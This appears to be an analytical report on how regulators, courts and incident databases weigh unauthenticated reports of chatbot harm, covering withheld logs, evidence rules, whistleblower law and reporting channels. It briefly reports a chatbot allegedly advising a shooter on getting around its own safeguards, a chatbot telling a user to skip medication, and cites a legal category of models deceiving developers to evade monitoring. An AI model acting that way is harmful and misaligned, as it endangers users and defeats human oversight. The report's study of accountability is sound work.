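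Users may also not know what the recipient of a report will hold against them. *Silence is Safest* (2018) argues that people and firms sometimes withhold information because silence is the safest choice when they are unsure what their audience wants. For example, a man whose chatbot gave him dangerous advice about drugs cannot be sure whether an official will focus on the advice or on his own involvement with drugs.

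Missing authentication should lower belief in an employee's report only slightly. An engineer who leaks an internal log may lose her job and face a lawsuit, so she has good reason to withhold it even if her report is true. Because few honest employees will produce authenticated records, their absence is almost as likely when a report is true as when it is false (a likelihood ratio close to 1). A lack of checkable details is stronger evidence against a report, since an employee can often give an investigator a date, the name of a meeting or a colleague to call, in confidence and at much less risk. If she is offered confidentiality and still gives no detail that anyone could check, it is reasonable to believe her report less.

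### When a company withholds its logs

Companies are closer to the apple seller's position than most reporters are. Outsiders know that companies keep logs, and a company can usually find a given conversation and send it to the user who took part in it with little effort. If the log showed that the user had invented the exchange, the company would have a good reason to produce it.

Suppose the user consents to disclosure, and the company would release the log 60% of the time if it cleared the company and 10% of the time if it proved the user right. The company would then refuse 90% of the time if the report were true and 40% of the time if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 2.25. A refusal would raise the probability that the report is true from, say, 30% to about 49%. But if the company refuses every such request, the ratio is 1 and the refusal is no evidence. A policy of never commenting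 on conversations therefore protects a company from this inference, even if the company adopted it for privacy reasons.

It can be hard to tell why a company refuses to release chat logs. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025) reports the estate's allegation that OpenAI was refusing to hand over the full chat logs. The logs may well be damaging, but the estate represents the victim and not the account holder, and a company might hesitate to give anyone a dead user's conversations without a court order. Without knowing how OpenAI treats similar requests when the logs would help it, an outsider can't estimate how strongly the refusal suggests that these logs are damaging.

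In July 2026, news publishers suing OpenAI over copyright asked a federal court to punish the company for its handling of evidence. CADE Project's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case* says they accuse it of deleting billions of potentially relevant ChatGPT conversations or making them unsearchable. "OpenAI chose obstruction," the publishers wrote in the motion, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes. OpenAI has denied wrongdoing in the dispute. If the publishers are right that the company disposed of logs it knew to be relevant, that would be much stronger evidence against it than ordinary deletion at a user's request.

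Refusing to publish a log is different from refusing to show it to the other side. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (Owen, 2026) reports that a California judge ordered the publication of logs that OpenAI had fought to keep secret. The logs contain ChatGPT conversations with an 18-year-old who killed eight people in a small British Columbia town in February 2026. Mother Jones had reported in September that ChatGPT advised the shooter on getting around its own safeguards, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. Publication should let other people check this claim. OpenAI's resistance was weak evidence for the magazine's account, since a company might want a mass killer's conversations kept private whatever they contained.

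*No news is good news* (2016) models managers who quickly release bad news because hiding it would expose them to lawsuits, so investors take silence to mean things are going well. This depends on managers expecting hidden bad news to come out. A company that is the only holder of a chat log has had less reason to expect that, although more rulings like the one in the Tumbler Ridge case would give it more reason.

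People may be too easy on a silent party that is known to have the information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran a simple game in which one player held private information and chose whether to disclose it to another. Players disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback. Regulators who deal with the same companies for years might get such feedback, but a member of the public who reads a "no comment" rarely finds out what was in the log. The experiment did not test how people treat someone who has no proof to give, so it can't show whether people are too hard on users.

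### How probable must a report be before anyone investigates?

A report can be more likely false than true and still deserve a look. Let *p* be the probability that it is true, *C* the cost of looking into it and *B* the benefit of finding a true case. Investigating pays when *pB* is greater than *C*, which means when

*p* > *C* ÷ *B*

If checking a report takes $500 of staff time and finding a true case prevents $20,000 in harm, a report is worth checking when its chance of being true is above 2.5%. Even the unauthenticated reports with a 4.1% chance of being true are worth checking. Checking all 730 would cost $365,000 and find about 30 true cases, preventing $600,000 in harm.

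That threshold is correct only if investigators always recognise a true case. If they recognise only half of true cases, the expected benefit halves and the threshold doubles to 5%, so the 4.1% reports no longer qualify. Investigators who cannot obtain the company's logs may miss that many.

A large increase in false reports could have the same effect. Language models make it easy to write plausible complaints, and a regulator that announced it would investigate anything might receive a great many. If false reports rose from 700 to 20,000 while 270 true ones still lacked authentication, an unauthenticated report would have a 1.3% chance of being true, and checking every one would take more work than it was worth. This is a good argument for some filter at intake. But asking for a date, the product's name and a way to contact the reporter might remove many of the false reports while losing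 far fewer true ones than a demand for authentication would.

Penalties need a higher threshold because a mistake hurts someone who did nothing wrong. Let *G* be the good done by penalising a company that is responsible and *H* the harm done by penalising one that isn't. The expected good is *pG* and the expected harm is (1 − *p*)*H*, so a penalty is worthwhile only when

*p* > *H* ÷ (*G* + *H*)

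If a wrongful penalty does nine times as much harm as a rightful one does good, the threshold for imposing a penalty is a 90% probability that it is rightful. Legal burdens of proof reflect similar judgments about which mistakes are worse.

Reversible measures, such as NEDA's removal of Tessa, fall in between. Suppose that wrongly switching off a chatbot for a week does a quarter as much harm as rightly switching it off does good. The threshold is then 20%, and an unauthenticated report with a 27.8% chance of being true would justify an investigation and the switch-off, but not a fine.

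### When do weak reports add up?

Suppose the probability that a chatbot has a particular fault starts at 1%, or odds of 1:99, and each report of the fault has a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning it is twice as likely to arrive if the fault is real than if it isn't. Five independent reports double the odds five times, to 32:99, or a probability of about 24%. If four of the five are copies of the first, they add no evidence, and the odds rise only to 2:99, or about 2%.

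Reports are independent in this sense if, once we know whether the fault exists, one report makes another no more or less likely. The second reporter can know about the first. Alexis Conason tested the chatbot Tessa because of Sharon Maxwell's post, but she saw its answers herself, so her screenshots were much more than a repetition of Maxwell's report. Reports from five strangers who had all misread the same confusing button would be less useful, because a single mistake would explain all five. A shared motive causes the same problem, as with the two viral Moltbook screenshots that came from people marketing AI messaging apps.

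Rejecting unauthenticated reports at intake also prevents them from being combined with later ones. Under the earlier 2.5% threshold, one report of the fault does not justify an investigation, because it raises the probability only to 2%. A second independent report raises it to 3.9%, which does. But if the agency discarded the first report for lack of proof, the second is assessed as if it were the first, and so is every later one. The agency could receive dozens of reports of a real fault without ever reaching the threshold. Keeping weak reports on file, marked as unproven, avoids this with little extra work, provided that someone checks them for copies.

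### What does a failed reproduction prove?

Investigators often check a disputed report by asking the AI system the same question again, and may conclude that the report was wrong if the system behaves properly. When the reported behavior is rare, a proper response is weak evidence for that conclusion, because the system would probably behave properly on a retry even if the report were true.

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 1,000 runs. The chance that 100 independent runs produce no dangerous answer is 0.999^100, or about 90%. If the report of the dangerous answer is false, that chance is 100%. The likelihood ratio of a failed reproduction is therefore about 0.9, which lowers the probability that the report is true only from 30% to about 28%. An investigator would need nearly 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once. A fault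 this rare can still reach many people through a popular chatbot.

All this assumes that the investigator tests the same system under the same conditions. If a change to the model or a missing custom instruction has made the dangerous answer impossible, the test won't reproduce it whether or not the report was true, so the result is not evidence either way.

Failure to reproduce is strong evidence against a claim that something happens often. If a chatbot gives the dangerous answer half the time, as a user claims, the chance that ten runs under the same conditions would all be clean is about 1 in 1,000. An investigator should therefore ask the reporter how often it happened before deciding how many runs to make, though most people will have seen it only once and won't know how often it happens.

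### Are some people believed too little?

The calculations so far assume that whoever receives a report judges the reporter fairly. The philosopher Miranda Fricker, in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), describes a common way this assumption fails. In what she calls testimonial injustice, a listener gives a speaker's word less credibility than it deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is. One of her main examples is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a Black man, although the evidence shows he is telling the truth.

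In Bayesian terms, a prejudiced listener uses the wrong likelihood ratio. Many people who report harm by chatbots are teenagers, or were mentally ill or in distress at the time, and an official might assume that such people often imagine or exaggerate. Some people who are delusional when they report harm will be wrong about what a conversation meant, but they may still be right about what the chatbot wrote. An official who doesn't separate these two questions will discount their reports too heavily.

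Fricker doesn't count innocent mistakes as testimonial injustice, so an editor who has good statistical reasons to doubt all unauthenticated screenshots equally commits no such injustice when one turns out to be real. NEDA's denial of Maxwell's account may also have been an innocent mistake.

A uniform rule of proof might even protect the people Fricker is worried about. Officials who decide case by case whom to trust may listen to a confident professional with a screenshot but not to a frightened teenager with the same screenshot. If a rule requires them to investigate every report that has a valid share link, their opinion of the teenager no longer matters. This is a serious objection to dropping authentication and relying on judgment alone.

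But the rule protects only people who can authenticate their reports, and some can't for reasons unrelated to their honesty. It would help the teenager who kept the conversation, but not one who deleted it in a panic or a bystander who never had access to the account. Making authentication sufficient but not necessary for an investigation would keep most of the protection without excluding these people. Officials would still have to judge the unauthenticated reports, and prejudice could affect their decisions. Asking everyone who files a report the same questions and recording the reason for each rejection would at least make that prejudice easier to detect.

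## What proof do courts, whistleblower laws and AI regulators ask for?

Neither the US Federal Rules of Evidence nor the main AI incident-reporting laws in California, New York and the European Union require a lab-verified transcript. A federal jury can see a screenshot if the person who took it testifies that it is genuine, even though courts have the best reason to be strict because they impose penalties.

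### How a screenshot reaches a jury

Rule 901(a), as printed in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2011), requires a party offering an item to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party claims it is. For a screenshot, the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find it genuine. If so, the screenshot meets this requirement for admission. If it is admitted, the jury decides how much weight to give it.

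The rule of evidence gives testimony from a witness who knows the item as its first example of how to meet this standard. If Sharon Maxwell had sued over the Tessa chatbot, she could have testified that she typed the questions and that her screenshots showed the answers. NEDA could have cross-examined her, called an engineer to testify and argued that the screenshots were fake. Those challenges would normally have affected how much weight the screenshots carried, not whether the court admitted them.

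Courts have long treated other digital records in much the same way. *Authenticating Digital Evidence* (Grimm, Capra and Joseph, 2017) lists emails, texts, tweets and Facebook posts among the items parties now commonly offer at trial, and Rule 901(a) applies to all of them. A bystander has more difficulty authenticating a chatbot conversation than the user who had it. The woman suing OpenAI as Doe can testify that she received a man's email, but she can't vouch for his conversations with ChatGPT because she never saw them.

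An excerpt is not inadmissible just because it is selective. Rule 106 lets the other side introduce any other part of the statement that the jury should, in fairness, consider at the same time. In a federal trial, a company that complained of "selective portions" could offer the rest of the conversation. If someone still has the rest, adding it is a better remedy for missing context than excluding the excerpt.

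Johnson (2025) argues that Rule 901 requires even less than courts usually suppose. On the conventional view, the party must support whatever facts make the exhibit relevant, but Johnson reads the rule as requiring support only for what the party claims about the exhibit. Under that reading, a family that offered a screenshot only as an image found on their son's phone could authenticate it by showing that it came from the phone. They would still need to persuade the jury that ChatGPT wrote the words.

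The low threshold leaves much of the decision about authenticity to the jury. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reproduces an abstract arguing that the system rests on an unstated premise that judges, jurors and lawyers can tell genuine from synthetic media well enough for the process to work. If they can't, admitting a record doesn't ensure a correct result. Jurors might believe a forgery, or hear so much about forgeries that they reject a real transcript.

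Judges have some control over the second danger. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel that drafts changes to the federal rules, points to two cases. In *United States v. Peterson*, an appeals court upheld a decision to exclude a demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nobody had connected it to the messages in that case. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a judge overturned a judgment for the defendant after its lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". A lawyer therefore needs some reason to call a transcript fake in court, whereas NEDA's spokesperson faced no such rule on Instagram.

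### What a certificate adds

Two further rules in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2024) let a party authenticate electronic records without calling a witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process that produces an accurate result, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. Under both, a qualified person signs a certificate, and the other side gets notice and a chance to object.

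An OpenAI engineer could certify a server log under Rule 902(13). A forensic examiner hired by the user could certify a copy of the user's phone under Rule 902(14), usually by showing that the original and the copy have the same hash, or digital fingerprint. Without the company's help, the user has only the second option, which proves less. It shows that the copy matches the phone, so the certificate would still be accurate if the user had forged the screenshot before the examiner copied the phone.

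The phrase "accurate result" can also mislead when the record is a chatbot conversation. It should mean that the system correctly recorded what the chatbot wrote. A certified log could accurately record ChatGPT calling a poisonous plant safe. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a related rule on machine processes and the criticism that its wording confuses authentication with reliability. The committee's notes distinguish the two, since a certificate under Rule 902(13) does not prevent anyone from objecting that the certified information is unreliable.

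Under both rules a certificate is optional, so a party without one can still authenticate evidence through a witness. A certificate mostly saves money and avoids a dispute over authenticity.

### The stalled rules on AI evidence

The committee has drafted two new rules on AI, and neither is in force. Proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party, without calling an expert, offers AI output that would count as expert opinion if a human gave it, such as a program's judgment that two artworks are similar. The party would ordinarily need an expert to show that the system was reliable. After mixed public comments, the committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to advance the rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

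Rule 707 would probably not affect most reports of chatbot harm. A family that offers a transcript to show what a chatbot told their son is not asking the jury to accept the advice as correct.

The other draft, Rule 901(c), concerns deepfakes and could affect such families more. A party alleging that generative AI fabricated an exhibit would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it did. The party offering the exhibit would then have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. According to the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough to meet that second burden.

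A user whose only evidence is a screenshot could fail the second step. The first step gives the user some protection, because a company could not trigger the inquiry just by calling the screenshot a deepfake. The draft would also treat similar forgeries differently depending on how someone made them. It covers text written by generative AI, but the ordinary low standard would still apply to a chatbot's reply that someone had rewritten by hand in a browser.

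The committee sees no need for the deepfake rule yet because courts have seen so few cases. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a challenge to evidence as a deepfake. The survey counted challenges, so it doesn't measure how many forgeries got through unnoticed. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether either rule is necessary. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

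### Who supplies the conversations

In three cases where chatbot conversations reached court, the arguments were mainly about context, privilege and privacy, not whether a transcript was forged. Adam Raine's parents quoted his chats in their complaint, and OpenAI then gave the court transcripts under seal. In *United States v. Heppner*, a fraud case in New York, federal agents seized records of the defendant's exchanges with Claude, and Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that legal privilege did not protect them. In the Tumbler Ridge case, a court ordered the release of logs that OpenAI wanted to keep secret.

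The largest disclosures have come in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the plaintiffs asked for 120 million conversations and that OpenAI offered 20 million with identifying details removed. When the magistrate judge ordered it to produce all 20 million, OpenAI (2025) filed a formal objection, but Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order, finding that the magistrate judge had adequately weighed users' privacy against the logs' relevance. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more.

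A lawsuit can thus obtain records that a complaint to customer support cannot, but it is very expensive. The publishers count at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six court-ordered settlement conferences before their latest request. A person with one disputed conversation would be asking for much less, but would still need a lawyer and a legal claim worth the cost. To start the case, that person would have to allege plausible facts, but would not necessarily have to attach the transcript. They would have to prove those facts later, when the court can help them get the evidence.

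### When a party destroys the logs

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) governs lost electronic records. It applies when a party should have kept information for a lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and nobody can restore or replace it. What the court may do then depends on the harm and the motive:

- If the loss prejudices the other side, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice. It might let the other side tell the jury about the loss, for example.
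- If the party intended to deprive the other side of the information, the court may presume that the information was unfavorable, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the case against the party.

The second tier resembles the inference a reader might draw when a company refuses to release a log, but it requires a finding of intent, not just carelessness. This makes sense because a company that deletes millions of conversations on a schedule will lose helpful ones along with damaging ones.

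The duty to preserve evidence begins when a party should anticipate litigation, and routine deletion before then does not breach it. An injured user who intends to sue therefore has reason to write to the company quickly, identifying the conversation and asking the company to keep the log. This duty also applies to users, so someone who deletes part of a chat history while preparing a lawsuit risks sanctions.

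In the copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. In their July motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that deletions continued after an order to preserve the logs. They ask the court to find that the logs show substantial copying of their work, forbid OpenAI from arguing otherwise, and instruct the jury accordingly.

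These are one side's allegations. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, in the San Mateo Daily Journal, reports that OpenAI has described its limits on sharing logs as protection for users. Privacy is a better reason for restricting access to a log than for destroying it during a lawsuit, though a company may also have promised users that it would delete their chats. If the court granted the publishers' request, they could establish a fact about conversations that nobody will ever be able to authenticate.

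### What must a whistleblower believe?

Whistleblower protection depends mostly on what the reporter believed at the time. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects certain employees of companies that train the AI models requiring the most computing power. An employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information she reports shows either a breach of the state's frontier AI law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require her to be right or to provide a log.

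SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal channel for anonymous reports, where the standard is good-faith belief. An employee who claims retaliation must show that her protected activity probably contributed to the company's action against her. The company, which holds the personnel files, must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same anyway.

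The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who had "reasonable grounds to believe" that what they reported was true. Its preamble extends protection to people who offer no positive evidence but raise reasonable concerns or suspicions, though it excludes unsubstantiated rumors. This standard is close to California's, and an engineer who heard a manager admit to hiding a dangerous test result could probably meet either one without a recording.

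The laws differ more in whom they protect. SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger they report must also come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A salesperson who sees evidence of a lesser harm must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The directive covers contractors, trainees and former staff as well as employees, but only for breaches of EU law in listed areas, which have included the AI Act since 2 August 2026.

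The False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, is stricter because it lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. It would matter if, for example, a company lied about an AI system's safety tests to win a federal contract. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 9(b) requires anyone alleging fraud to describe the circumstances "with particularity", which courts usually take to mean who did what, when, where and how.

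Some whistleblowers have lost because they lacked records. In *Clausen v. Laboratory Corporation of America* (2002), a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a whistleblower's suit over unnecessary medical tests because he had not identified any bill sent to the government. But in *Grubbs v. Kanneganti* (2009), another appeals court let a doctor's suit continue without copies of the bills, because he alleged a scheme in detail and gave good reason to infer that false bills followed. The *Clausen* court based its ruling on missing details and did not require an authenticated document. But details such as invoice numbers usually come from records, so an insider without access to records could still lose.

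### Protection without an answer

A whistleblower law can protect an employee from being fired without requiring anyone to act on her report. California's SB 53 allows the attorney general to pass an employee's report to other authorities but sets no deadline for investigating it. The law does entitle an anonymous reporter inside a large developer to monthly updates on the company's own investigation.

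The EU directive goes further, because authorities must normally acknowledge a report within seven days, follow it up diligently and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. They can still conclude that the evidence is too weak. A whistleblower under the False Claims Act has an unusual advantage, because she can generally continue the lawsuit herself if the government declines to take it over.

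An employee can therefore receive full legal protection for a report that changes nothing. Her protection doesn't show whether the report was wrongly dismissed or sensibly set aside because the evidence was weak.

### Where can someone report an AI incident?

The main channels differ in who may use them and what triggers a report.

| Channel | Who reports | What triggers or supports a report | Start date |
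|---|---|---|---|
| California's public form | Anyone | A critical safety incident, described in four required items | January 2026 |
| California's developer duty | Frontier developers | A critical safety incident, within 15 days of discovery | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A critical safety incident, within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident, without undue delay | 2 August 2025 |
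| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A causal link to a serious incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one | Originally 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Office whistleblower tool | People with professional ties to a model provider | Information about a suspected breach | November 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 85 | Anyone | Grounds to consider that someone has breached the Act | 2 August 2026 |

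California's incident report form is the clearest test of whether a regulator demands authentication from the public. SB 53 requires the form to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The law does not list a transcript, authenticated or not, among these items. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the reporting page of the state's emergency services office (Cal OES), invites developers and members of the public to submit reports confidentially.

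The required items may still be hard to supply. Someone hurt by an AI agent might not know whether a company was using it internally, and would need to understand a technical definition to explain why the incident qualifies. But these are requests for information, and a reporter who does not know an answer can say so.

After receiving reports, the office "shall review" those from developers and "may review" those from the public. An official could therefore ignore every public report without breaking this provision. This favors developers, who are better informed, but they can report an incident only after they discover it. In the Philadelphia police case, Anthropic took about two months to detect and report what its model had done.

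New York's law puts its main reporting duty on companies. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that registration has opened for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation. Companies must report within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days, so they have less time to establish exactly what happened before reporting.

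Article 73 of the EU AI Act explicitly allows a provider to report a harm before proving that its system caused it. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. It can send an incomplete report first. The duty applies to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone most rules for these systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so the reporting duty will probably have little practical effect until then.

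General-purpose models, including those behind the best-known chatbots, come under Article 55 if they pose systemic risk. The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how developers can comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to look for serious incidents in media reports, social media posts and incident databases as well as in their own monitoring. In effect, they agree to read unverified material that an authentication requirement would exclude.

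### Reports that no transcript would save

One way to find out why a channel excludes a report is to ask whether an attested transcript would change the result. In California, it would not for much of what people report about chatbots.

The California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorized access to, or alteration or theft of, a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

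Maxwell's dieting advice fits none of these. The Raine family's allegations about one teenager's suicide probably don't either, even if OpenAI confirmed every message, because a chatbot encouraging a user is not obviously a loss of control. The Medicare breach in Australia is closer, but no reports suggest it caused injury or damage on the scale of a catastrophic risk. The fourth kind of incident happens largely where only the developer can see it. The public can therefore use the state's form mainly to report events that they will rarely witness.

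A narrow definition can be reasonable, because an emergency office looking for threats to dozens of lives might miss one among thousands of complaints about bad advice. But the people excluded need somewhere else to take their complaints, and better authentication would not provide that.

SB 53 exempts incident reports and employee reports from the state's public records law, on the ground that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From January 2027 the emergency office must publish anonymized totals each year, but only for incidents it has reviewed. A report from a member of the public that nobody reviewed need not appear. Outsiders therefore could not tell from the published figures whether officials were reading every report carefully or setting aside true ones for lack of proof.

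### What became of the complaints to the FTC?

Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, show what people report when nobody demands proof. Through a public records request, WIRED obtained 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT that the agency received between January 2023 and August 2025. Many were about ordinary problems such as cancelling a subscription, but seven alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to severe delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises.

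In one of the seven, a mother in Utah said that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She might never have been able to open his account, but the FTC still recorded her complaint. It does not verify consumer reports before adding them to Consumer Sentinel, a database that law enforcement agencies can search. It also tells people that it can't resolve individual cases.

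The public does not know what the FTC did with these seven complaints. In September 2025 it ordered OpenAI and six other companies to provide information about how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency began another investigation in the summer of 2026, into possible consumer protection violations. The complaints may have influenced either inquiry, but neither announcement establishes a connection, and lawsuits and press reports about chatbot harms were also prominent by then. The FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential, so the lack of a public reply does not show that officials dismissed the complaints.

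In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate that about 0.07% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, that comes to about 560,000 people. OpenAI estimated that a further 0.15% of users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent.

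OpenAI was counting signs of distress, whatever their cause, while the seven complainants alleged that the chatbot had made things worse. Many of the people OpenAI counted would have been unwell without ChatGPT. But if ChatGPT had worsened the condition of only one in a thousand of the 560,000, that would be 560 people in one week, compared with seven complaints in more than two and a half years.

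Most people in a crisis probably don't think of writing to a trade regulator, and some may not recognize that anything is wrong. Others may have stayed silent because they thought an official wouldn't believe them, and a form that asks for no proof would do little to change that.

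## Do AI incident databases leave out real cases that lack proof?

AI incident databases miss many real cases, but a lack of proof is probably not the main reason. The two public databases considered here are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly wealthy countries). Neither requires an authenticated record, but both cover only certain kinds of events and rely on accounts that someone else, usually a news organization, has already published.

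### What the AI Incident Database accepts

The editors of the AI Incident Database record reports and incidents separately. A report is a source document, such as a news article, and an incident is the editors' short account of an event, with one or more reports attached. Incident numbers on the database's website have reached at least 1697.

The October 2026 edition of the guide by Atherton and McGregor gives editors five questions to ask before they create an incident:

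1. Is there a specific event, and not just a general risk or trend?
2. Does the source establish that an AI system was involved, even if nobody knows the exact model?
3. Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
5. Is the evidence adequate?

A demand for authentication would belong under the fifth question, which sets a mild standard. At least one source must support the essential event, and editors must be able to express any uncertainty without turning the record into speculation. Editors don't need a log, a signature or the company's confirmation. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), written by three people from the project, explains that the choice between an incident and an "issue" usually depends on whether someone alleges that harm has occurred.

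The guide also ranks the sources that an editor can use to establish a new incident.

| Rank | Preferred source | Avoid when possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A public document that directly establishes the event, such as a court filing or a regulator's notice | Documents that are inaccessible, fragmentary or impossible for ordinary readers to interpret |
| 2 | An independent report with clear sourcing and a stable web address | A paywalled article when an equally good free one exists |
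| 3 | A specialist or local source with unique facts | Rewrites that add no reporting |
| 4 | A first-hand social media post, if it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it | Screenshots or reposts with no recoverable provenance |

First-hand posts rank last among the acceptable sources. An editor could have used Sharon Maxwell's Instagram post about the Tessa chatbot before any newspaper covered it, by saving a copy. A screenshot that has passed through five anonymous accounts is discouraged, but editors may depart from the guide's rules when following them would make a record less accurate or less fair to the evidence.

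The ranking favors people who can afford a lawyer. If a family sues an AI company, its screenshots become part of a court filing, the first kind of source on the list, even though a complaint is only one side's account. Without a lawyer, the same family would have only a social media post with the same screenshots. This is partly justified, because a court can punish a lawyer who files baseless allegations.

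Publication is a much firmer requirement than authentication. The submission form asks for a stable web address and a publication date, and the final checklist requires the main source to be public. A mother who has her son's chat logs therefore has to post them, give them to a reporter or file them in a lawsuit before the database can use them. If the conversation is about someone's health, publication may be a harder requirement to meet than authentication, since a company could confirm a log privately.

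Editors can correct a record after accepting it. Under the guide, they should revise the record or pause work on it if later reporting undermines a central claim, for example by revealing that a forensic report was forged. If they can no longer support the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify or remove the incident. This makes accepting a weak report less risky, although people who read the first version may never see the correction.

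### How editors handle missing facts

In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents in the database and concluded that some uncertainty is unavoidable. They distinguish facts that are unavailable to an editor from facts that are unattainable for anyone. A chat log on a company's server is unavailable, but its contents are unattainable if the company never recorded the conversation or someone destroyed the log. Nobody can run the events again, so the answer to whether the harm would have happened without the AI system is often unattainable too.

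Paeth and colleagues infer that even a law requiring companies to report incidents would leave gaps, and that databases need ways to work with incomplete information. One is a classification scheme called Goals, Methods, and Failures, which annotators had applied to 188 incidents by 2024. The annotators mark each technical finding as "known" or "potential" and save the supporting passage and their reasoning. Other editors can later upgrade or downgrade the finding.

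For example, an annotator might label it "known" that a chatbot recommended a dangerous diet and "potential" that a faulty software update was the cause. This is a good way to keep a doubtful claim without endorsing it. But the labels cover how a system worked and why it failed, not how likely a screenshot is to be genuine. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the database's core editing method did not explicitly address such uncertainty. The 2026 guide mostly handles doubt through words such as "reportedly" and optional notes, which are harder to search or count than a label would be.

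### Reporters as the first filter

The OECD's monitor has no intake for the public yet. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it finds cases through Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models do the rest:

1. A small model, GPT-4o mini, discards AI-related events that seem to involve neither harm nor a plausible risk of it.
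2. A larger model, GPT-4o, classifies each remaining event as an incident (actual harm), a hazard (potential harm) or unrelated.
3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way. If they disagree with the event's label, the most common label among the articles wins.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles, and it says the monitor probably covers only a subset of incidents. It is developing a process for open submissions. Until that opens, a case needs news coverage to be included. An authenticated transcript is not enough without it, and a case that rests on one blurry screenshot can be included if a newspaper reports it.

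The AI Incident Database accepts more kinds of source, but it also relies heavily on news. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) compiled 9,705 articles from both collections and AIAAIC, another public repository, and describes every entry as based on published news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) used the same three sources to study 1,331 incidents involving children. Each account came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none came directly from a child. The study adds that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, warns that reliance on the media also over-represents large, English-speaking companies.

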